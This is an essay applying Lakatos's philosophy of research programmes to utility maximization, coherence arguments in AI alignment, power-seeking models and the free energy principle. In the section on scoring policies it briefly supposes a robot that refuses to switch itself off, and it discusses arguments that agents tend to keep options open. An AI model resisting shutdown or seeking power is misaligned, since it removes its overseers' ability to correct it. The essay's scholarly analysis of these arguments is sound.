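The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed both Neptune and Vulcan, each time positing an unseen planet to explain a known planet's unexpected orbit, as the scientist in Lakatos's story does. To explain the orbit of Uranus, he calculated where the unknown planet would have to be, as John Couch Adams did independently in England. Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune on the first night he looked, 23 September 1846, within one degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted.

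Mercury's orbit also didn't match predictions. Its perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun, mostly because the other planets pull on Mercury. In 1859 Le Verrier found that their pull didn't account for 38 arcseconds of this movement per century. The modern figure is 43, or about one degree every 8,400 years. Le Verrier suggested that one or more unknown bodies were circling inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, then reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun, and Le Verrier announced a new planet, Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, and a few thought they had seen it, but nobody could confirm a sighting.

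Le Verrier reasoned the same way about Neptune and Vulcan. In each case, Newton's laws and the list of known bodies implied an orbit that the observed planet did not follow, so either the laws were wrong or the list was incomplete. He kept the laws and proposed another body whose mass and path would produce the discrepancy, and which should be visible if one looked in the right place. Both hypotheses protected the same hard core, and both were theoretically progressive because each predicted something that nobody had seen. Le Verrier was as honest about Vulcan as he was about Neptune. Vulcan turned out not to exist, but nobody could have discovered that in 1859 by examining his argument alone.

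Astronomers kept Newton's theory after they failed to find Vulcan, and some tried other repairs, such as a cloud of dust near the Sun. Lakatos thought this reasonable, because he held that a failure refutes a programme only once a better one exists. The better programme has to explain what the old one explained and predict new facts, and some of those predictions have to come true. Einstein's general theory of relativity met these conditions. It accounted for the planets about as well as Newton's theory did, and it correctly predicted the bending of starlight that Eddington's expedition measured in 1919. It also explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet, and on Lakatos's view the orbit became evidence against Newton's theory only then.

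By the same standard, the failure of the bat hypothesis about peppered moths does not refute natural selection. Ten such failures would not refute it either, if biologists kept replacing the failed hypotheses with ones that correctly predicted something new.

### What counts as a new fact

Lakatos at first counted a fact as new only if nobody yet knew it. Astronomers had known about the 43 arcseconds in Mercury's orbit for decades, so by this definition explaining them earned Einstein's programme no credit, although physicists thought it one of the theory's best successes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that Lakatos accepted an amendment from his colleague Elie Zahar, under which a known fact also counts as new for a programme if no rival predicts it and the programme's hard core was not devised to explain it.

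Two explanations of Mercury's orbit show why this is an improvement. General relativity implies that a planet's perihelion advances on each orbit by the angle

Δφ = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit and e a measure of how elongated it is. Astronomers had values for all of these without using the unexplained part of Mercury's motion. For Mercury the angle is about 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians, and over the 415 orbits that Mercury completes in a century it adds up to 43 arcseconds. Nothing in the formula can be adjusted to get a different answer.

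In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall had suggested instead that gravity weakens with distance r as 1/r²⁺ᵟ, slightly faster than Newton's 1/r². This moves Mercury's perihelion by about πδ radians on each orbit. Hall set δ to 0.00000016, which gives 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians, the same as Einstein's formula. But he chose that value to fit Mercury's motion, so Mercury could not have counted against his law. The law was still testable, because the same δ also has to hold for the Moon. It would move the Moon's closest point to the Earth by roughly 140 arcseconds per century more than Newton's law does, and Ernest Brown's work on the Moon's motion soon ruled that out.

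Zahar's wording makes novelty depend on what scientists were trying to do, which is awkward because Einstein had hoped since 1907 to explain Mercury's orbit. John Worrall, another philosopher from Lakatos's circle, preferred to ask whether scientists used the fact to build the hypothesis, above all to set its adjustable numbers. Hall used Mercury's orbit in this way, but Einstein did not. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because Mercury had some influence on which theory Einstein ended up with. An earlier version gave only 18 arcseconds, which was one of his reasons for abandoning it.

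The choice between these readings matters most when the data came before the theory. Lakatos noticed that, on his original definition, the same theories and evidence could form a progressive or a degenerating series, depending only on which came first. The economist John Maynard Keynes had argued long before that the support evidence gives a theory can depend only on the theory and the evidence, not on their dates. Worrall's reading largely meets this objection, because it makes support depend on whether the evidence could have gone against the hypothesis. Anyone who builds a framework for describing behavior needs such a reading, since most of the behavior has already been recorded. They can still test the framework on old data if they set some aside while deciding the details it leaves open, as machine learning researchers do when they keep a test set out of training.

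Lakatos also wanted to count a known fact as new if a theory reinterprets it. Johann Balmer published a formula for hydrogen's spectral lines in 1885, and Bohr derived it in 1913 from the energies of electrons. Lakatos counted this as a new fact about energies. This standard is too generous, because a framework that can redescribe anything could then produce unlimited new facts. Bohr deserves credit instead for calculating the formula's constant from the electron's mass and charge and Planck's constant, when Balmer had to fit it to the observed lines.

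### Feyerabend's objection

Lakatos set no time limit on how long a programme could degenerate, because it might still recover. His example was the programme of William Prout, a physician who claimed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's is about 35.5, and in 1860 the chemist Jean Stas declared the theory unfounded. Half a century later, Ernest Rutherford's school found that atoms of one element can have different weights. Ordinary chlorine averages about 35.5 because it is a mixture of about three parts of weight 35 to one part of weight 37. Lakatos thought nobody ever had a rational reason to drop Prout's programme.

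Paul Feyerabend, who dedicated his book *Against Method* to Lakatos as "friend and fellow-anarchist", saw a dilemma in this. If scientists must leave a degenerating programme, chemists would have had to abandon Prout's. If they may stay for as long as they like, the method never requires anyone to do anything, and it is hard to distinguish from "anything goes". Feyerabend compared it to a state whose police may call people criminals but may never arrest them.

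Lakatos replied that his method appraises programmes and does not give scientists advice. In the radio talk he allowed them to stick with a degenerating programme and try to turn it around, provided that they "keep the record public" by admitting which predictions failed and which repairs they made only afterwards. But he did give advice in a 1971 essay, where he wrote that journals should refuse papers from people who stick to degenerating programmes and that foundations should refuse them money. He had planned a full answer to Feyerabend but, as Motterlini (2013) notes, died in February 1974 without writing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his letters contain no developed answer either, and the problem is still open.

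Feyerabend is right that Lakatos's method doesn't specify when to abandon a programme, but a public record of its predictions is more useful than he allowed. People can sensibly use a weather forecaster's record to decide whether to take an umbrella. Similarly, someone who has to act on a programme's predictions needs to know how the earlier ones turned out, even if its supporters are entitled to carry on.

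An assessment by Lakatos's standard can still mislead anyone who treats it as a forecast. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with the one explaining them by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn reported very large gains in IQ scores from one generation to the next. Heredity could not explain these gains, because the higher scorers were the children and grandchildren of the lower scorers, and the environmental programme took the lead.

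### Laudan's objection

The American philosopher Larry Laudan objected in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that hard cores change. Eighteenth-century Newtonians treated absolute space and time as beyond question, but by the middle of the nineteenth century many Newtonians no longer did. Hall's proposal also fits Laudan's point, because it altered the law of gravitation, which Lakatos had placed in the hard core, yet it looked like a small correction to Newton's theory rather than a new programme.

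Laudan therefore replaced research programmes with research traditions. A research tradition is a set of general assumptions about what kinds of things exist in a field and how to study them. Its supporters always treat some of these assumptions as untouchable, but which ones can change over time. Laudan judged a tradition by weighing the number and importance of the problems its theories solve against the anomalies and conceptual difficulties they leave. He also distinguished accepting a tradition from pursuing it. Scientists should accept the tradition that has solved the most, but they may reasonably work on a newer one that is solving problems faster. This partly answers Feyerabend, because a poor record should affect whether scientists rely on a tradition but need not stop them from working on it.

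Laudan's description fits the history of science better than Lakatos's, but it makes evasion easier. If supporters may revise anything gradually, they can keep a famous name, claim every past success under it and drop whatever failed. Lakatos's fixed core guards against this but is too rigid. A workable compromise is to let the core change, but require supporters to write it down at a given date and treat any later difference as a revision to the core.

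With these amendments, one can judge any framework by asking:

- Which claims do its supporters refuse to give up, and where have they written them down?
- Can they work out from the framework what to study next, before a failure forces them to?
- When a prediction failed, what did they change, and did the change predict anything new?
- Have any of those new predictions come true?
- Which of the facts that it explains did they use to build it or to set its adjustable numbers?
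- Would the auxiliary hypotheses have given the same predictions without the hard core?
- Does a rival explain the same facts and correctly predict more?

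## Utility maximization: how it can fit any behavior and which restrictions give it content

If the hard core of utility maximization is only that every agent maximizes some function, no behavior can refute it, because anyone can write down such a function for any behavior. Supporters make the claim refutable by restricting the function, and how much behavior it then rules out depends on which inputs they allow the function to have.

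### A utility function for every policy

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, generalizes his twitching robot to any agent at all. An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does after every possible history, and a history is everything it has observed and done so far. For any policy, let

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

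An agent gets one point at every step where it follows the policy and loses a point whenever it departs from it. Shah also applies this scoring to an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A.

As a commenter on Shah's post pointed out, the recipe can fail if an action can end the run. Suppose a policy makes a robot switch itself off at the third of a hundred possible steps. Following the policy earns three points. A robot that refuses to switch off loses the third point, but it can follow the policy from then on and finish with 99. We can fix this by scoring only complete histories, giving 1 to a history if every action in it is the one the policy takes, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy then has an expected utility of 1, the highest possible, because chance affects what it observes but not whether it follows the policy.

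If the agent acts at random, the utility function has to give 1 to every action it might take. For an agent that might do anything, the function is therefore constant, and every action is optimal.

People were arguing about such functions years before Shah's post. In a 2011 exchange on LessWrong, a forum where much early alignment work appeared, one commenter claimed that a utility function can describe anyone's behavior, if necessary by including "a strong preference for sneezing at 3:15:03pm October 8, 2011". A critic called this a Texas sharpshooter utility function, after the man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. The critic said one might as well give a rock a utility of 1 for lying there and 0 for leaping into the air. The first commenter replied that simpler functions usually fit people better, because people mostly act for comprehensible purposes. This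 reply is sensible, and methods that infer an agent's rewards from its behavior need some such preference among functions, but it adds a claim about people that isn't part of the framework itself.

The constant function and the sharpshooter's function fit any behavior for different reasons. A sharpshooter's function, once written, allows only one action at each step. It seems safe from refutation only because its author saw the behavior before writing it. The constant function allows every action, even if its author never changes it, so researchers have to exclude it by assumption. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) does this by giving zero probability to functions that rate every outcome the same.

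### What happens if utility is money

One way to restrict utility is to say what it consists of. Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, distinguishes the claim that people maximize utility from the claim that they maximize explicit payoffs, such as the money in an experiment. Experiments can contradict the claim about payoffs, and those using the ultimatum game have done so. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money. If the other accepts, each gets the proposed share; otherwise both get nothing. A player who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible. Joseph Henrich and his colleagues studied the game in several cultures and found that players rarely reached this outcome.

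People also often prefer a certain $10 to a 2% chance of $1,000, although the gamble pays $20 on average. Economists can explain this by assuming that utility grows more slowly than money. If it grows as the square root, the certain $10 has a utility of √10, or about 3.2, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.02 × √1,000, or about 0.6. This explanation is reasonable as long as economists keep the square root, because it then predicts other choices. For example, it predicts that the same person would give up the certain $10 for a 50% chance of $50, which has an expected utility of about 3.5. Hodgson objects that the theory doesn't require economists to keep the square root. They can always add another source of utility, such as a dislike of gambling.

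### The revealed-preference test

Economists can get a testable claim without specifying the whole utility function. Hodgson reports that in 1937 Paul Samuelson saw that "all types of observable behaviour" might result from assuming that people maximize utility. A year later he proposed a restriction. A buyer who chooses one bundle of goods when another is affordable should never choose the other bundle when the first is affordable.

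Suppose a buyer has $10 a day to spend on apples and pears. On Monday apples cost $2 and pears $1, and the buyer buys 4 apples and 2 pears. On Tuesday apples cost $1 and pears $2, and the buyer buys 2 apples and 4 pears. On each day the chosen bundle costs $10, and the other day's bundle would have cost $8.

Assume that the buyer's utility depends only on the two quantities, that the function stays the same from day to day, and that more of either fruit is always better. On Monday the buyer could have had 3 apples and 4 pears for $10, which is better than 2 apples and 4 pears. So

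U(4,2) ≥ U(3,4) > U(2,4).

On Tuesday the buyer could have had 4 apples and 3 pears for $10, so

U(2,4) ≥ U(4,3) > U(4,2).

These cannot both be true, so no such function exists. This result requires all three assumptions. For instance, without the assumption that more is better, a constant function fits both days.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat extended this to any finite list of purchases. The test is to look for a chain of bundles in which the buyer chose each bundle when the next was affordable, and chose the last when the first would have cost less than the buyer spent. A stable utility function that favors more can fit the purchases if and only if the list contains no such chain. Passing is informative only if the prices and budgets made failure possible. If prices stay the same over two days and the budget doubles from $10 to $20, a buyer who spends all of it each day cannot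 fail, because the second bundle was unaffordable on the first day.

Now let utility depend on the date. For x apples and y pears, let

U = x⁴y on Monday and U = xy⁴ on Tuesday.

Both functions still give a higher score to more of either fruit, as long as the buyer has some of each. On Monday, 4 apples and 2 pears score 4⁴ × 2 = 512, the highest score that $10 can buy, while 3 apples and 4 pears score only 324. On Tuesday the scores are the same with the fruits swapped, so the violation is gone. But a similar function fits any purchase of both fruits that uses up the day's budget, if each quantity is raised to the power of its share of the spending. If tastes may change every day, utility maximization therefore rules out almost nothing.

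Letting tastes depend on the day of the week but not on the date is a smaller concession that would keep some of the content, because next Monday's shopping could still refute the utility function for Mondays. Hodgson would object, as with the diner's steak, that no two Mondays are exactly alike, but economists can answer him by listing beforehand which circumstances matter.

### Boland's defense

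Boland concluded that the logical form of the maximization hypothesis makes criticizing it futile, because the list of things a person might be maximizing is endless.

Hodgson accepts that evidence cannot refute the bare claim of utility maximization, and he thinks many critics lost arguments because they didn't realize this. In the 1970s, for example, development economists argued over whether peasants were rational. Critics cited behavior that looked irrational, but supporters could always reinterpret it as rational. But one can criticize a claim without trying to refute it. "To maximize its utility" may be an irrefutable answer to why the chicken crossed the road, but, as Hodgson notes, we learn nothing about chickens or roads from it.

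Boland's argument also protects only the bare claim that people maximize utility. The buyer of apples and pears refutes the more specific hypothesis that all buyers have a stable taste for more fruit, and economists need some hypothesis of this kind to make predictions. The bare claim is a hard core in Lakatos's sense, so Lakatos would have judged economists by what their changes to the protective belt, the auxiliary hypotheses around that core, predict.

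### The coherence argument

Another argument for utility maximization, which alignment researchers often make, is that an agent will throw away things it values if it does not maximize expected utility, and that a sufficiently capable AI system won't do this.

The argument leans on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries, each of which gives a probability to every outcome in some set. A utility function represents these preferences, in the sense that the agent always prefers the lottery with higher expected utility, if and only if they meet four conditions:

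- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to an equal chance of B when the alternative in both cases is the same C.

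People use money pumps to show that violating these conditions is costly. A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off for certain. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, discusses an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go from there to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, where it has $150 less than when it started. As with Mongin's consumer, no function that assigns a value to being in each city fits these choices, because San Francisco would have to be worth at least $150 more than itself.

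Stephen Omohundro brought arguments of this kind into discussions of AI in 2007 and 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed them. In the version Ngo quotes, Yudkowsky argues that strong enough optimization should remove any wasteful behavior that humans could easily foresee. We should therefore be unable to predict any particular way a highly optimized agent will violate the conditions.

The theorem does have content when somebody fixes the outcomes. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) mentions the Allais paradox as a case where expected utility is unintuitive, and it is also a case where people violate it. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Let u₀, u₁ and u₅ be the utilities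 of winning nothing, $1 million and $5 million. The first preference implies

0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀,

and the second implies the reverse. No choice of the three numbers can satisfy both, however strange the person's tastes. The only way out is to change the list of outcomes, for instance by saying that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than ordinarily winning nothing. With four outcomes instead of three, the contradiction disappears.

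### World states and world histories

Shah objects that the theorem rules out almost no behavior when the outcomes are entire histories of the universe. An agent lives through only one history, and some ranking always puts that history at the top. He sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function would be about anything narrower than entire histories. He also argues that utility functions over histories are not dangerous in general. Suppose a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and by mistake it gives 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe. The function is slightly wrong, but an agent that maximizes it need not cause a catastrophe. Shah argues that the familiar fear that slightly wrong goals lead to disaster concerns goals that are wrong about some broad matter, such as whether people care if their experiences reflect reality.

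Ngo argues that if outcomes are histories, the traveler who goes in circles may simply like circular trips and have paid $150 for one. Since Yudkowsky treats this traveler as incoherent, he must mean something else by an outcome, most naturally a world state, which is a snapshot of the universe at one instant. But Ngo points out that no theorem requires an agent's utility function to be about states rather than histories.

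Defining utility over states also causes problems, because it rules out goals that seem reasonable, such as writing a book that somebody reads every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment can't show whether the author succeeded, because records disappear and people can fake them. In a similar example that Shah suggested to Ngo, a musician wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely remembering the rest.

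The traveler also never returns to exactly the same state, because by the end of the trip they are a little older and have new memories. If preferences can depend on any such difference, no trip can reveal circular preferences over states either. The claim has content only if we group states by the features that humans consider important, and Ngo thinks the standard arguments no longer apply once we do. He later lost confidence in the two definitions he had used but stood by the broad point.

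Ngo is right that the theorem doesn't supply the grouping, but he gives up on the grouping too soon, because further observation can help show whether the traveler enjoys the ride. Someone who pays $150 for the pleasure of going round should be interested in a cheaper loop through other towns, and should lose interest if a train covers the same ground with the blinds down. A free ticket straight to the next city should appeal to someone who only ever wants to be there.

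### Agents that cannot compare everything

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a different objection in 2023. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects four conditions with a utility function, but the claim that an agent will lose out by violating a condition needs a separate argument with its own assumptions. Shah replied that one can also prove small theorems about losses, for example that an agent that cannot be money-pumped has no circular preferences. But Shah's theorem assumes completeness, which Thornley thinks is the weak point.

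Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If they were indifferent, they would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If they still prefer neither after the dollar is added, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. No utility function over these options can represent this gap, because it would have to assign the same utility to the album, the egg, and the egg plus a dollar, even though the person prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone.

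A trader could try to money-pump this person by offering the album for their egg, then offering the egg minus a dollar for the album. Since they have no preference at either step, they might accept both trades and end up a dollar poorer. They can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Having turned down the egg, they would refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. Thornley shows that if an agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and plans ahead, this rule blocks every pump of this kind and never requires the agent to act against a preference.

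Shah can still write down a utility function for this agent, as he can for any agent, because his function ranks histories. Taking the smaller prize after refusing the egg then counts as a different outcome from taking it at the start. But Thornley's agent has no utility function over eggs, albums and dollars, which are the things one would want to make predictions about.

John Wentworth once agreed that gaps in an agent's preferences can be harmless. His example was an agent that prefers anchovy pizza when it has anchovy and mushroom when it has mushroom, and so never trades. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell instead argue that a system with incomplete preferences can commit itself to more complete ones that do strictly better, even when judged by its original preferences.

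A committee of two members, each with a veto, shows how an agent could come to fill gaps in its preferences. Suppose one trade would give the first member 10 points and take 1 from the second, and another would do the reverse. Each member vetoes the trade that would hurt them, so neither gains anything. If they agree beforehand to allow both trades, each gains 9. Thornley's rule stops an agent from losing what it had, but the rule alone does not secure gains like these. However, the committee can make this agreement without deciding how to compare everything else it might ever face. Wentworth and Lorell have a good reason to expect agents under pressure to fill some gaps, but they have not proved that agents will fill all of them.

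The usual way of collecting human preferences cannot reveal whether people have such gaps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) observes that the data for aligning AI systems generally come from people who must say which of two options is better, and may not answer that the two are incomparable. Forcing a choice can make a fully rational person look less than rational. The paper calls the procedure "flawed from the start", which is too harsh if gaps turn out to be rare. Experimenters could find out how rare they are by slightly improving one option and checking whether choices shift toward it, as they should if the person was merely indifferent.

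### Whether it pays to be unexploitable

The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that advanced AI systems will avoid every possible money pump. He points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when no member has them. If Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y from best to worst, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Yet companies run this way have survived fierce competition.

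Bales argues that avoiding these losses brings little benefit. A money pump harms an agent only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right things to trade. Such a person may find fraud or threats easier, and consistent preferences don't protect against either. Violating continuity doesn't even expose an agent to a proper money pump. The worst anyone has shown is that such an agent might pay a penny to avoid some bad outcome, however small the risk, which is not a certain loss.

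Consistency can also take too much computation to achieve. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which draws on Bales, cites a result that for a large class of utility functions, no agent can work out in a reasonable time which choices would satisfy the conditions, so agents with these utility functions have to approximate.

The comparison with company boards is limited, because a board makes a few large decisions a year and would notice if it kept paying to reverse them, whereas an AI system might make millions of small trades with strangers who can study its habits. Bales accepts that pressure against exploitation could push AI systems towards expected utility maximization, mostly in situations where exploitation is likely. This is plausible, but supporters of the claim would have to say how closely AI systems will approximate expected utility maximization, and in which situations.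 Otherwise they can describe any departure from it as part of the approximation.

### How defenders reply

Some defenders say that the argument does not need the claim Shah attacks. On their reading, it starts from an agent that already pursues goals and concludes that expected utility is the right way to model that agent. This version is much easier to defend, but it cannot show that AI systems will pursue goals.

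Others argue that training would remove a preference for circular histories, even though no theorem forbids one. Developers often grade a system on the results it achieves, and a system that runs in circles achieves less. This argument is persuasive where it applies, and it predicts that systems graded on results should waste less as training goes on. But it depends on the premise that developers grade results. A developer who graded each action by whether a supervisor approved of it would put much less pressure on the system to care about results.

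A third reply is that most of Shah's policies are impossible to build. If an agent receives one of two signals at each step, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible sequences of signals after 300 steps, or about 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No machine could store an arbitrary response to each. Real policies must therefore come from something compact, such as a goal combined with a method of planning. But the rule "always twitch" is also compact, so this reply doesn't exclude it.

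*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as sound but says it overlooks that if modeling something as a maximizer is useful, its behavior will also seem goal-directed. For example, someone who knows that a chess program plays to win can predict that it will beat a beginner without being able to predict any of its moves. The utility function that rewards a robot's twitches allows no similar prediction. Usefulness for prediction seems to be the right standard for judging a framework in use, but the coherence argument does not show that modeling future AI systems as maximizers will meet it.

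Katja Grace of AI Impacts defends a weaker conclusion, that coherence pushes agents towards goal-directed behavior without guaranteeing it. The traveler example shows how this could happen. If the traveler wants several things and stops going round in circles, they have $150 more to spend on the others and will look more purposeful. This depends on the traveler already having those other wants, so a robot that only twitches would not become goal-directed by becoming more coherent.

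### What the theorems assume about outcomes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes a given set of outcomes. It does not determine what belongs in the set, or when two events count as the same outcome. Afriat's test likewise assumes a list of goods, and the economist decides that Monday's apples and Tuesday's are the same good.

These decisions can change what a theory predicts about AI. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* represents an agent's final goals as a utility function over final outcomes, and assumes that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely function. Suppose such an agent faces two doors. One leads to a single outcome and the other to a choice among three, and the agent never values two outcomes equally. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favorite, so it takes the second door with 75% probability. This is a simple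 version of the idea that agents with very different goals tend to keep their options open.

Now let utility also depend on the route, and suppose there are three ways of walking through the first door. Each door then has three possible histories, and the probability falls from 75% to 50%. The agent tended to keep its options open only because we assumed that nothing but final outcomes mattered. The paper mentions the argument from sure losses as one possible reason to expect a highly optimized agent to maximize expected utility. But an agent with preferences over routes can avoid sure losses just as well, so the argument gives no reason to expect 75% rather than 50%.

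Researchers who study goals in AI systems therefore have to choose what a system's preferences can be about. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), for example, measures how goal-directed a system is only relative to a chosen set of variables that its utility may depend on. This choice is an auxiliary hypothesis that researchers can test separately. A system that cares only about final outcomes should give up nothing to reach the same outcome by one route rather than another. If it does give something up, some difference between the routes matters to it, and the researchers have to include that difference in how they define outcomes before they make the next prediction.

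## Free energy minimization: what the principle says and what must be added to test it

The free energy principle has the same weakness as utility maximization. Anyone who can choose the probability distribution after watching a system can make any behavior fit, just as they could by choosing a utility function. Karl Friston proposed the principle as an account of the brain, but he and his colleagues now apply it to any object with a boundary. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) applies it to product design.

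### Surprisal and free energy

Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass. Call this observation o, and let s be its hidden cause, which is either a predator or the wind. A generative model gives a probability p(o, s) to each combination of observation and cause. Say that a predator is nearby 10% of the time and then makes the grass rustle with 90% probability. The rest of the time, the wind makes it rustle with 10% probability. Then

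p(rustle, predator) = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09,

p(rustle, wind) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09,

and the total probability of a rustle is 0.18. The surprisal of an observation is −ln p(o), which is higher for less probable observations. For the rustle it is −ln 0.18, or about 1.71.

Half of that total comes from predators, so after hearing the rustle the animal should put the chance of a predator at 50%. This updated probability is the posterior, p(s|o). With two causes it is easy to calculate, but with millions of possible causes the sum for p(o) becomes too long. Variational free energy avoids the sum by using a guess, q(s), about the cause:

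F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(o, s)].

Because p(o, s) equals p(s|o) times p(o), the logarithm splits into two parts:

F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s|o)] − ln p(o) = KL(q, posterior) − ln p(o).

The first part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the guess is from the posterior. It is zero if they match and positive otherwise. The second part is the surprisal. Free energy therefore can't be lower than surprisal, and a system that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprisal low.

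If the animal ignores the rustle and still puts the chance of a predator at 10%, the divergence is 0.37 and the free energy is 2.08. If it raises its guess to 50%, the divergence falls to zero and the free energy falls to 1.71. No other guess can lower it further, but the animal can still do so by acting, for example by moving to a place where the grass seldom rustles, or by slowly revising its model. Friston therefore treats perception, action and learning as ways of reducing the same quantity.

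### Why any habit avoids surprise

*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* asks what things must do if they exist, whereas many biological theories ask what things must do in order to exist. To exist as a separate thing, a system needs a settled pattern of behavior and a boundary, which Friston and his colleagues call a Markov blanket. Once we know the state of the boundary, knowing the inside tells us nothing more about the outside, and vice versa.

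A system with only one variable, x, shows what follows from having a settled pattern. Let x be an animal's body temperature, which random disturbances keep nudging up and down. If the share of time it spends at each temperature, p(x), no longer changes, then its average movement f(x) has to cancel the spreading effect of the disturbances:

f(x) = Γ d ln p(x)/dx,

where Γ is the strength of the disturbances. The right-hand side is positive where p rises with x and negative where p falls. On average, then, the temperature moves toward values that are common for this animal, which are the ones with low surprisal. (With several variables, a system can also circulate among equally probable states.) Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, describe the mathematics built on the principle as formalizing a truism: "on average, systems will do what it is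 that they do on average".

Because p records the system's own habits, the principle doesn't rule out any habits. Suppose an animal spends 90% of its time in water and 10% on land. Its surprisal is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 in water and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 on land, so it "avoids surprise" by mostly staying in water. An animal with the opposite habits has a surprisal of 0.105 on land and 2.303 in water, so it "avoids surprise" by mostly staying on land. An animal that divides its time equally has a surprisal of 0.693 in both places, so neither is more surprising than the other. A rock that the tide covers 90% of the time has the same surprisal values as the first animal, even though the rock doesn't move.

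A fish that gets stranded and dies doesn't refute the principle either, because on Ramstead and colleagues' account, something that enters states uncharacteristic of it stops existing as that thing.

The surprisal values would rule out some behavior if a biologist got them from something other than where the animal is found. A biologist who saw that the animal has gills could predict that it will spend most of its time in water and try to return if put on the shore. Either prediction could fail, but both come from the gills, and the biologist could have made them without mentioning surprisal.

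The derivation also assumes conditions that real systems may not meet. Animals age and die, so their habits never fully settle, and matter keeps passing through their boundaries. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) argues that many such criticisms apply to an older version of the theory, in which the boundary stays fixed. Newer versions describe a system's whole path through time and don't require it to have settled. Whether a given brain or AI system meets the conditions is an empirical question. If it doesn't, the principle doesn't apply to it, but no observation of the system could show that the principle is false.

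### The same problem in a theory of reading

Psycholinguists have a theory that the effort of reading a word rises in proportion to the word's surprisal under some model of the language. This is not the free energy principle, but it leaves the same blank. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, shows that if researchers may choose any language model, the theory fits any pattern of difficulty. Let d(w) be the difficulty of word w in some context, and define

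q(w) = exp(−d(w)) / Σ exp(−d(w′)),

where the sum covers every word that could come next. The surprisal of each word under q is then its difficulty plus a constant, as the theory requires. Cotterell compares this to the tautology about survival of the fittest. He wants researchers to derive the language model from facts about readers, such as the limits of their memory, just as the propensity interpretation bases fitness on an organism's traits.

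Cotterell argues that for two decades researchers had an independent source for the model, because they estimated it from large collections of text. This implied that language models that predict text better should also predict reading times better, and at first they did. In 2023, however, Oh and Schuler reported that beyond a certain size, models that predicted text better were worse at predicting reading times. Some researchers suspect this happened because the predictions were taken from the models' last layer, since predictions from middle layers still match reading times well.

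Surprisal theory was therefore testable as long as researchers estimated the language model from text. If a researcher picks whichever model best fits the reading times, that fit is not evidence for the theory. The water and land example also needs probabilities that come from something other than the behavior they are supposed to explain.

### From utilities to probabilities and back

The exponential formula also turns utility functions into probability distributions. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), John Wentworth shows that for any utility function u over a finite set of states, there is a distribution

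p(x) = exp(u(x)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(u) over all the states. Taking logarithms gives −ln p(x) = ln Z − u(x). Since Z is the same for every state, a state has lower surprisal exactly when it has higher utility. An agent that minimizes expected surprisal under p therefore makes the same choices as one that maximizes expected utility. If water has a utility of 2.197 and land has 0, the exponentials are 9 and 1, so the probabilities are 90% and 10%.

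Wentworth's title comes from information theory, where an efficient code uses short descriptions for probable states and long ones for improbable states. Suppose a code is designed for worlds that probably contain a finished house. A pile of lumber then takes more bits to describe than a house, so a builder who turns the lumber into a house shortens the description of the world.

The translation works only if Z is finite. If an agent gets one point for each paperclip and the number of paperclips has no limit, the exponentials add up to infinity and no such distribution exists. The translation also isn't unique, because doubling every utility leaves the agent's choices the same but changes the probabilities from 90% and 10% to 98.8% and 1.2%.

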